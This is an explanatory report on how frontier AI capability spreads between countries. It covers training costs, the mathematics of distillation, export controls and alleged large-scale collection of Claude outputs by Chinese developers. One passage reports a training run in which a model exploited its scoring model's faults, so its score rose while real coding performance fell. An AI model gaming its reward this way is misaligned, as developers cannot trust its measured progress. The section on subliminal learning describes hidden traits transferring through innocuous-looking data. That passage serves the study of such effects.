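# How frontier AI models, data and know-how spread between countries

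## The ways AI capability moves between countries

AI capability spreads between countries when developers in one country become able to build or run systems like those first built in another. Companies cause some of this spread on purpose, by publishing models and research. They try to prevent other kinds, as when a competitor collects a model's answers in breach of the provider's terms or an employee leaves with secret files. Public debate has focused on movement from the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to China, home of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Capability also moves in the other direction. The research group Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), notes that the best-funded labs can copy from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models.

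Governments care about these routes largely because limits on computer chips achieve less if capability also arrives in ways that need few chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can obtain. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to restrict the computing power, or compute, that those companies can use for frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

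### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. Training adjusts those numbers. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model or train it further.

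Most people use a model without ever having a copy of its weights. They type into a chat application, or their software sends requests through an interface called an API, while the model stays on its provider's servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training data or training code.

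In pre-training, the first stage, developers gather trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and computer code, and remove duplicates and junk. At each position in this text, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

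Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses much the same procedure on a far smaller collection of requests paired with good responses. These examples are the scarce input. People can write them, which is slow and expensive, or another model can generate them.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model needs no example answers to imitate. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can do the scoring. Models trained this way often produce a reasoning trace, a long stretch of step-by-step working, before they answer. Generating the attempts takes most of the training time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which documents two models for Cantonese, reports that generation took 81% of the time in the main RL stage for the smaller model and 87% for the larger.

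Few developers publish what each training stage costs, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did so for a model with 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days of work on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens, with two short follow-on stages, took 47 of those days. SFT, RL and a step that trains on pairs of better and worse answers took the other nine. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $2.75 million. The team later ran RL for another 21 days on 224 chips to improve the model, adding roughly 113,000 chip-hours to the original 1.4 million.

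That bill understates what a newcomer would need. The team had already worked out its recipe on smaller models. It also trained on a great deal of text written by other models. Nathan Lambert, a member of the team, says in the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that producing this text took "millions of GPU hours" on a supercomputer and rented cloud machines. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) Producing the text may therefore have used more chip time than the training itself. Epoch AI finds that commercial labs usually spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and that even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, with far smaller budgets, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

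A finished model is the product of data, chip time, the results of many experiments and the judgement of the people who chose which experiments to run. A developer abroad can acquire some of these without repeating the work.

### The channels

| Channel | What moves | Can the originator take it back? | Does the originator consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Answers, code, sometimes reasoning traces | No, though the provider can refuse further requests | To ordinary use, yes; to training a competing model, usually no |
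| Datasets | Text, worked examples, practice tasks | No, once others have copies | Yes, if the compiler published them; the writers of the text may never have agreed |
| Weights | The whole trained model | No | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Published methods | Papers, code, training recipes | No | Yes |
| People | Skill, judgement, memory of what failed | No, though contracts and secrecy law limit what a leaver may use | The employee does; the former employer may not |
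| Theft | Weights, source code, internal documents | No | No |

The third column is so uniform because of copying. A hosting site can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them or post them elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies.

A company can cut off access to a model it keeps on its own servers, but not to a model whose weights others have already downloaded. Anthropic cut off access in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend any foreign national's use of two new models. To be sure of complying, it switched them off for all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It could not take back the text that customers had already received.

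Consent is hardest to establish for model outputs. Providers sell them and allow almost any use, but they usually forbid distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, when the buyer aims to make a competing product. Nobody in the dispute objects to the technique itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation, calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and small developers also worried about the ban on competing uses and debated it in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded during 2024, with no action against any smaller model builder.

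Stealing a model's weights would transfer more capability in one step than any other channel, but it is also the least documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public cases as of December 2025, though it expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Why compute is different

Factories make chips in known numbers, the chips cross borders with paperwork, and a large collection of them needs a building and a power supply. When one developer uses an hour of chip time, no one else can use that hour. None of this applies to text or model weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights at two bytes each, so its file is about 64 gigabytes. It fits on a memory stick, and a thousand people can copy it without depriving anyone of it.

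A government can therefore require a licence for chips and have some hope of enforcing it. This left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country without importing any. The US Commerce Department issued a rule to address this in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule aligns remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of the technology. Chips in a data centre, or a group of linked ones, need a licence if the total processing performance supplied to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries exceeds a fixed limit. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also abolished the export-control category for model weights that the previous administration had created in January 2025.

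Model outputs can partly substitute for chips, so a lab's chip count doesn't fully show how much compute it can use. A lab short of chips can pay a foreign provider to generate training text on the provider's chips. Lambert, in Interconnects, calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" and thinks it is far easier to get into a forbidden API than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips and set them up. Anthropic, which has long supported chip controls, argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too. These positions are compatible, because a developer needs very little hardware to collect text but a good deal more to train a large model on it. RL also requires the developer's own model to generate attempts on the developer's own chips.

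### A developer with few chips

Suppose a company in a country with no frontier lab owns 64 advanced chips and wants a model that reasons well in the national language. Running day and night, the chips provide 1,536 chip-hours a day. Published projects give a rough idea of what the company could do with that much computing, though this comparison crudely treats different Nvidia chips as equal.

Repeating the original Olmo 3 run from scratch would take the imaginary company about two and a half years. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a more modest project, a "sovereign" model meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Training that model cost about €500,000 and took about 250,000 chip-hours, which would take more than five months on the company's machines. Pre-training used some 235,000 of those hours, and the later fine-tuning and alignment only about 4,000.

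Downloaded weights save the most, because they let the company skip nearly all of pre-training. The remaining work depends on how much the company wants to change the model. The project behind *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) continued the pre-training of an existing model on nearly a trillion more tokens. Its recorded stages took about 53,000 chip-hours, of which RL took only 763, and the same work would take the company five weeks. In the Cantonese project, by contrast, the main RL stage took 1,697 chip-hours, while continued pre-training, SFT and preference training together took 327. The company could repeat that work in two days, even including the failed RL attempts. Both totals are minimums, and the Indic figure leaves out tests, discarded runs and the computing used to translate text.

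Published datasets reduce the time developers spend gathering and cleaning data before training. The Olmo 3 team released its entire pre-training mix, along with its supervised fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning tasks. A company in another country can start from these and focus on collecting text in its own language, which foreign datasets are likely to lack.

Foreign model outputs help most at the SFT stage. The company could ask a frontier model for several thousand worked solutions in the national language instead of hiring people to write them. It might not need that many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Outputs can also supply tasks for RL, or scores for the model's attempts at them, but they cannot replace the attempts. Generating these attempts becomes the obstacle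 at the scale of a serious commercial model. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the RL stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion weights, took three weeks on 512 chips and cost about $530,000. The imaginary company would need five and a half months for that stage alone.

Published methods reduce the number of experiments a company needs to run at every stage. If a paper reports which mixture of data worked, a company need not test ten others. It may still have to run some experiments. The Olmo 3 team had to try several settings for each post-training run because theory does not yet predict the best ones, according to Ettinger and colleagues. A company that learns a method must also still train its own model. Epoch AI points out that even if a lab understood a rival's innovation on the day of release, it would still have to launch a training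 run of perhaps three months, and the rival would make further progress in that time.

An experienced engineer from abroad would save time, though how much is harder to measure. The Olmo 3 team lost at least one day of a five-day RL run to crashes and instability, and someone who has seen such failures before may know how to fix them. Stolen frontier weights would let the company skip every stage, though 64 chips might be too few to run a very large model at a useful speed. The company would still need chip time for every answer it gives customers, however it got its model.

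### Main events, January 2025 to November 2026

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matches OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).
- **May 2025:** The US Commerce Department says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chips and some model weights (Morrison Foerster).
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).
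- **23 February 2026:** Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department requires a licence for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
- **30 June 2026:** The department withdraws that requirement, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
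- **September 2026:** Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation from US models, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** The US rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect (Morrison Foerster).

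## How one model is trained on another model's outputs

Distillation started as a way for a company to shrink its own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. The three Google researchers had large networks that were accurate but too expensive to run for many users, so they trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a large one, the teacher, assigned to every possible answer.

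Much of the useful information in a model's output is in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. A network that correctly recognises a photograph of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "rubbish lorry", but one still many times larger than it assigns to "carrot". A student model trained only on the label "BMW" does not receive this information.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A network first computes a raw score for each possible answer. It turns the scores *v* into probabilities *p* with the formula

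*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/*T*)

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value evens out the probabilities, so that differences among unlikely answers have more effect on training. The student computes its own probabilities *q* at the same temperature, and training minimises

*L* = −*T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ − *λ* log *q*ₖ

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The optional second term, which has a small weight *λ*, rewards the student for giving the known correct answer *k* a high probability at temperature 1. The factor *T*² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

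Suppose a teacher model is continuing "The capital of Australia is" and its scores for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "carrot" are 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At temperature 2 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the student's probabilities at temperature 2 are 60%, 10% and 30%, its loss is 1.01 before the *T*² factor, and would fall to 0.83 if it matched the teacher exactly. Training therefore raises the student's probability for "Sydney" and lowers it for "carrot". If the student had only the word "Canberra" to learn from, training would lower the probabilities of both wrong answers.

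Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors and a large one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for other digits had given it information about which of them looked a little like a 3.

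### When the buyer sees only text

To use the loss above, a developer needs the probability that the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. An API that returns only text provides the tokens the model picked, without these probabilities. Lambert concludes in Interconnects that distillation in the original technical sense is impossible with the models that companies sell through such APIs.

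The substitute comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, ran a teacher over a set of sentences, collected its translations, and trained the student on them as if they were ordinary training data. If *y* is the teacher's answer to a request *x*, the loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The student is trained with the same next-token loss as in pre-training, applied to the teacher's answer. If the student gave the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.22, and most of the correction applies to the third token. Ideally, the loss would average over every answer the teacher might give, weighted by its probability. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) explains that there are too many possible answers to list, so developers use the most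 likely one. With an API, they can also ask the teacher the same question several times and train on all the answers, which recovers some of the information lost by using only one.

Epoch AI calls describing training on another model's text as distillation an abuse of terminology. But the broad usage has persisted, and it is what American companies mean when they accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models.

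### What a teacher is used for

| Use | What the teacher supplies | Does a text-only API suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The probability of every possible next token | No |
| Writing answers | Text | Yes |
| Writing reasoning traces | The working before the answer | Only if the developer can get the working out |
| Inventing tasks | Questions, programs that test code | Yes |
| Grading attempts | A verdict or score, written as text | Yes |
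| On-policy distillation | The probability of each token the student wrote | No |

**Writing answers** is the simplest use of the other model. The developer sends it requests, stores the replies and fine-tunes their own model on the pairs. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), says that a typical collection has around a million requests and that finding good requests is now often the hardest part.

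**Reasoning traces**, the working a model writes out before its answer, give a student model much more to imitate than the answers alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace can run to thousands of tokens. Some providers hide the traces for this reason. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, returned only a summary, and Lambert suspects in Interconnects that Google stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. He thinks that data without the traces would be very hard to train on.

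A teacher model can **invent tasks** so that people don't have to write them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten factual questions and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 more in the same style. Model-written questions can be as good as human ones. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues compared sources of mathematics problems. Students trained on the best model-written set averaged 58.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 58.5% for those trained on the best human-written set. A teacher can also produce tests for checking answers. DeepSeek had one of its older models write programs that generate test cases for 7,655 competitive programming problems, then discarded the faulty cases, according to the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

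**Grading** by a model is useful during reinforcement learning when a simple checker is not enough. DeepSeek gave one of its models the question, the reference answer and a new attempt, and had it return "correct" or "incorrect". For open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, DeepSeek had the model compare pairs of replies, and used 66,000 of these comparisons to train a separate scoring model. Using a scoring model is riskier, because training can exploit its faults. In one DeepSeek run, the score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that this helped DeepSeek much, because there were few exchanges and, as he later wrote, the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders at scale.

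**On-policy distillation** deals with a weakness of training on the teacher's text. During such training, the student always continues something the teacher wrote. In use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes the remedy: the student writes the answers and developers query the teacher on them. The teacher doesn't write anything. It computes the probability it would have given to the tokens that the student chose. The usual loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

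Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)]

summed over possible tokens *v*. It is zero when student and teacher agree, and large when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives little probability. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the logarithm for that token is log 10, or 2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

Developers have found that they can manage with less than the full sum. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) uses only a short list of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. *Motif 3* (2026), which combines seven specialist teachers into one student, uses only the teacher's log probability for each token the student wrote. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports comparable or better results from knowing only whether the teacher's probability is higher or lower than the student's. But an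 API that returns only text does not reveal even that. In practice, developers need the teacher's weights, which they have if they made the model or if somebody published it. This makes an open-weight teacher more useful for this purpose than an equally capable closed one.

Once a good teacher model has been trained, on-policy distillation takes much less computing than reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this is because reinforcement learning provides only one score for a whole attempt, however long, while a teacher provides a signal at every token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both methods on a model with 8 billion weights that had already trained on teacher-written text and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours,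 while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Distillation also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* replicates the saving in computing.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023 there was good reason to think that training a model on a rival's text achieved little. Small teams were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and claiming that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues, at Berkeley, tested this by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving,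 the fine-tuned models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the models' errors.

Two other results in that paper have held up better than the claim in its title. Training on the 6,000 factual questions brought the student close to ChatGPT on questions of that type, so narrow imitation worked. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data did.

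Reasoning traces changed this kind of training in January 2025, when DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on about 800,000 examples associated with its R1 model. Some 600,000 contained worked reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. DeepSeek had generated several attempts at each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. These student models received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for R1 and for the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

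| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

To test whether the teacher was necessary, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distilled data. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. The choice of student also mattered. A 70-billion-parameter student built on Meta's Llama scored 70.0%, slightly less than the Qwen student, even though it was more than twice as large.

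Epoch AI says these student models had access to R1's probabilities, but the DeepSeek paper mentions only fine-tuning on text samples. If they were trained only on text, someone with R1's text and none of its weights could have done the same, which matters for the dispute over closed models.

Several things had changed since the Berkeley study. The base models were much better, and the training set was almost 30 times larger than the largest that Gudibande's team used. A reasoning trace also contains the steps a model takes to reach an answer, including checks and corrections, and the student can reuse those steps on new problems. One can also read the R1 result as a large-scale example of the narrow imitation that already worked in 2023, in a field where computers can check answers and the base model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

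Two months before R1, a study led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University reached a similar result with a teacher whose reasoning was hidden. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which was already strong in mathematics. They fine-tuned it first on solutions that a small OpenAI model had rewritten in longer, more detailed steps, and then on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from OpenAI's o1 series. Because the o1 models showed only a summary of their reasoning, the team prompted them to expand that summary.

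The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12. The study's title presents this as surpassing o1-preview, but the margin was only one problem, and o1-preview was not the teacher. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) identifies the teacher as o1-mini, which solved 21, so the student had closed only part of the gap. Huang's team were uneasy about their success. They argued that many laboratories were doing the same thing without admitting it, and that researchers who rely on the shortcut may never learn to work without it.

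They also trained a general-purpose Qwen model on 10,750 English and Chinese examples of o1-style mathematical reasoning and tested it outside mathematics. The training raised its scores for general answer quality, from 77.2 to 87.2 on one test, and made it less likely to go along with false premises in a question. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of Chinese factual questions from 69.1% to 62.7%, and slightly reduced its overall safety score.

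### Which teachers teach best

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset and found that the most capable model was not the best teacher. In each experiment, they produced 31,600 examples in one particular way, fine-tuned the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them, and averaged its results on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. To compare teachers, they changed only the model that wrote the answers.

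| Teacher | Student's mathematics average, taught mathematics | Student's code average, taught code |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 27.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 49.0 | 0.5 |

QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of science entrance-exam questions. Nobody has fully explained why. Teachers differ in how they write, and some styles may suit a given student better than others. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) notes that traces from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models tend to be concise, while R1's tend to be more detailed.

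Other results were just as unexpected. Removing answers that looked wrong brought no clear benefit, and collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting one answer each to many more questions. The team used these findings to build a set of 1.2 million examples, with all answers written by QwQ-32B. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size.

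These results weaken the idea that a follower needs constant access to the newest American model. Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 teams have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. He warns in Interconnects that text from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student worse for no obvious reason. However, most of the public evidence comes from small students and from mathematics and code, so a large student learning to operate software may need a different kind of teacher.

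### How many tokens, and what they cost

DeepSeek's training set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Pre-training Olmo 3 took 5.5 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many.

Estimates of how much text Chinese developers may have collected from Claude are much less certain, because Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Epoch AI estimates 100 billion tokens for MiniMax, assuming at least 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Lambert, in Interconnects, estimates about 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot AI together, based on over 13 million and over 3.4 million exchanges respectively, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. If the exchanges were only as long as DeepSeek's training examples, MiniMax's 10 million would total about 54 billion tokens.

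The costs in the last column below are calculated at $10 per million tokens, a round figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. They are proportional to the price, so a price of $5 would halve them.

| Collection | Items | Tokens per item | Total tokens | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's training set | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.3 billion | $43,000 |
| MiniMax, Epoch AI's estimate | 10 million | 10,000 | 100 billion | $1 million |
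| MiniMax and Moonshot AI, Lambert's upper assumption | 16.4 million | 25,000 | 410 billion | $4.1 million |

Real bills would differ because an exchange includes both the text a customer sends and the text the model writes, and providers commonly charge less for the text sent. Coding agents also tend to resend the conversation so far with every request, so a token count can include the same passage many times and exceed the amount of distinct text worth training on.

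Even so, the cost is small for a company that trains large models. A developer that owns the teacher model pays even less. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating its fine-tuning data at 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, which is about $2.30 per million tokens kept. Lambert thinks a dataset of around 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training, and compares it with the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

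### Traits that pass unnoticed

A student model can pick up more than its developer wanted. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text, where certain groups of tokens keep recurring. A developer can find and delete such phrases, but in subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data contains nothing visible to remove.

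*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a second, fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases, it answers "cat" far more often than it did before the fine-tuning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that the first model's preference for a colour also made the second model favour similar colours more.

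Nief's team found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights instead. With a LoRA addition of the right size, the share of answers showing a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it fell to 12.9% when the team removed the standard opening instruction used in training.

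This makes hidden transfer from an American model to a Chinese one look unlikely, particularly because the teacher and student in the experiment were copies of the same model. But Cloud's team had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so the question remains open.

### What distillation leaves undone

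Small student models have a narrower range of abilities than their teachers. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but only 47% as high on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would get 25% of the questions right. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could be as broadly capable.

This makes it easy to choose benchmarks that make a distilled model look better than it is. The same tiny student beats GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, on both AIME and MATH-500. But it scores lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%) and on a programming test (16.9% to 32.9%). Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall.

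Huang and colleagues say that the teacher's ability limits how capable the student can become. Lambert disagrees in Interconnects, citing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It outperformed the larger Claude Opus for a time, he thinks largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus. The limit also applies only to imitation, since a student can keep learning after it has imitated its teacher.

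Most of that further learning is reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation can replace some of it, as it did for Qwen3, but a company copying a closed model can't use that model as the teacher for this method. It has to do the reinforcement learning itself or find a teacher whose weights it has. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a rival's answers as the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running extensive reinforcement learning. He expects such fine-tuning to help most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of worked examples.

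## The collection of US model outputs by Chinese developers

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic, which counts the requests that reach its servers and tries to work out who sent them. OpenAI, Google and the US government have made similar accusations but published fewer numbers. The accused companies have said little and the Chinese government calls the accusations groundless, but Chinese researchers describe some of this collection in their own papers.

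### The disclosures

Anthropic made the first detailed accusations in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to collect outputs, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some requests, DeepSeek asked for politically safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

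OpenAI had complained to Congress earlier that month about Chinese companies' "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work (The Express Tribune, 2026). According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) says that Google made a similar accusation in February. Google has also published a threat report on the subject.

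In April the White House took up the complaint in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The memo described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. In June Anthropic wrote to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. Reuters saw the letter, and Freifeld (2026) reported its figures in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

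On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not mentioned. The agencies listed teacher models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude. Two days later, Anthropic published a threat report that accused seven Chinese developers of distilling from Claude since February.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | What the developer sought | Source |
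|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot AI | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Not reported | Freifeld |
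| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, agent tasks, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity | Anthropic, September |
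| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading | Anthropic, September |
| SenseTime | Not stated | No count | Users' conversations with Claude | Anthropic, September |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No count | Coding, agent tasks | NSA, CISA and FBI |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that they don't show which company collected fastest. DeepSeek's July total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but it covers only two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 1.6 million for Alibaba if its count covers all of May, June and July. Xiaomi averaged about 20,000 a day.

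The two Alibaba rows overlap by five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic used the same method both times, no more than about 29 million of the later total can date from before 6 June. That leaves about 122 million for the next eight weeks, or 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day Anthropic reports. Either Alibaba collected outputs faster after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

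A developer may also benefit from an exchange with Claude without ever training on the text. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June, and says that most of them were used to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. It says that Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant, to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning and to work on model design. SenseTime had Claude write the code for its distillation and monitor training runs.

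On the other hand, the table leaves out collection from other companies' models, because Anthropic can count only requests to Claude. The agencies say that MiniMax also distilled from Google's Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

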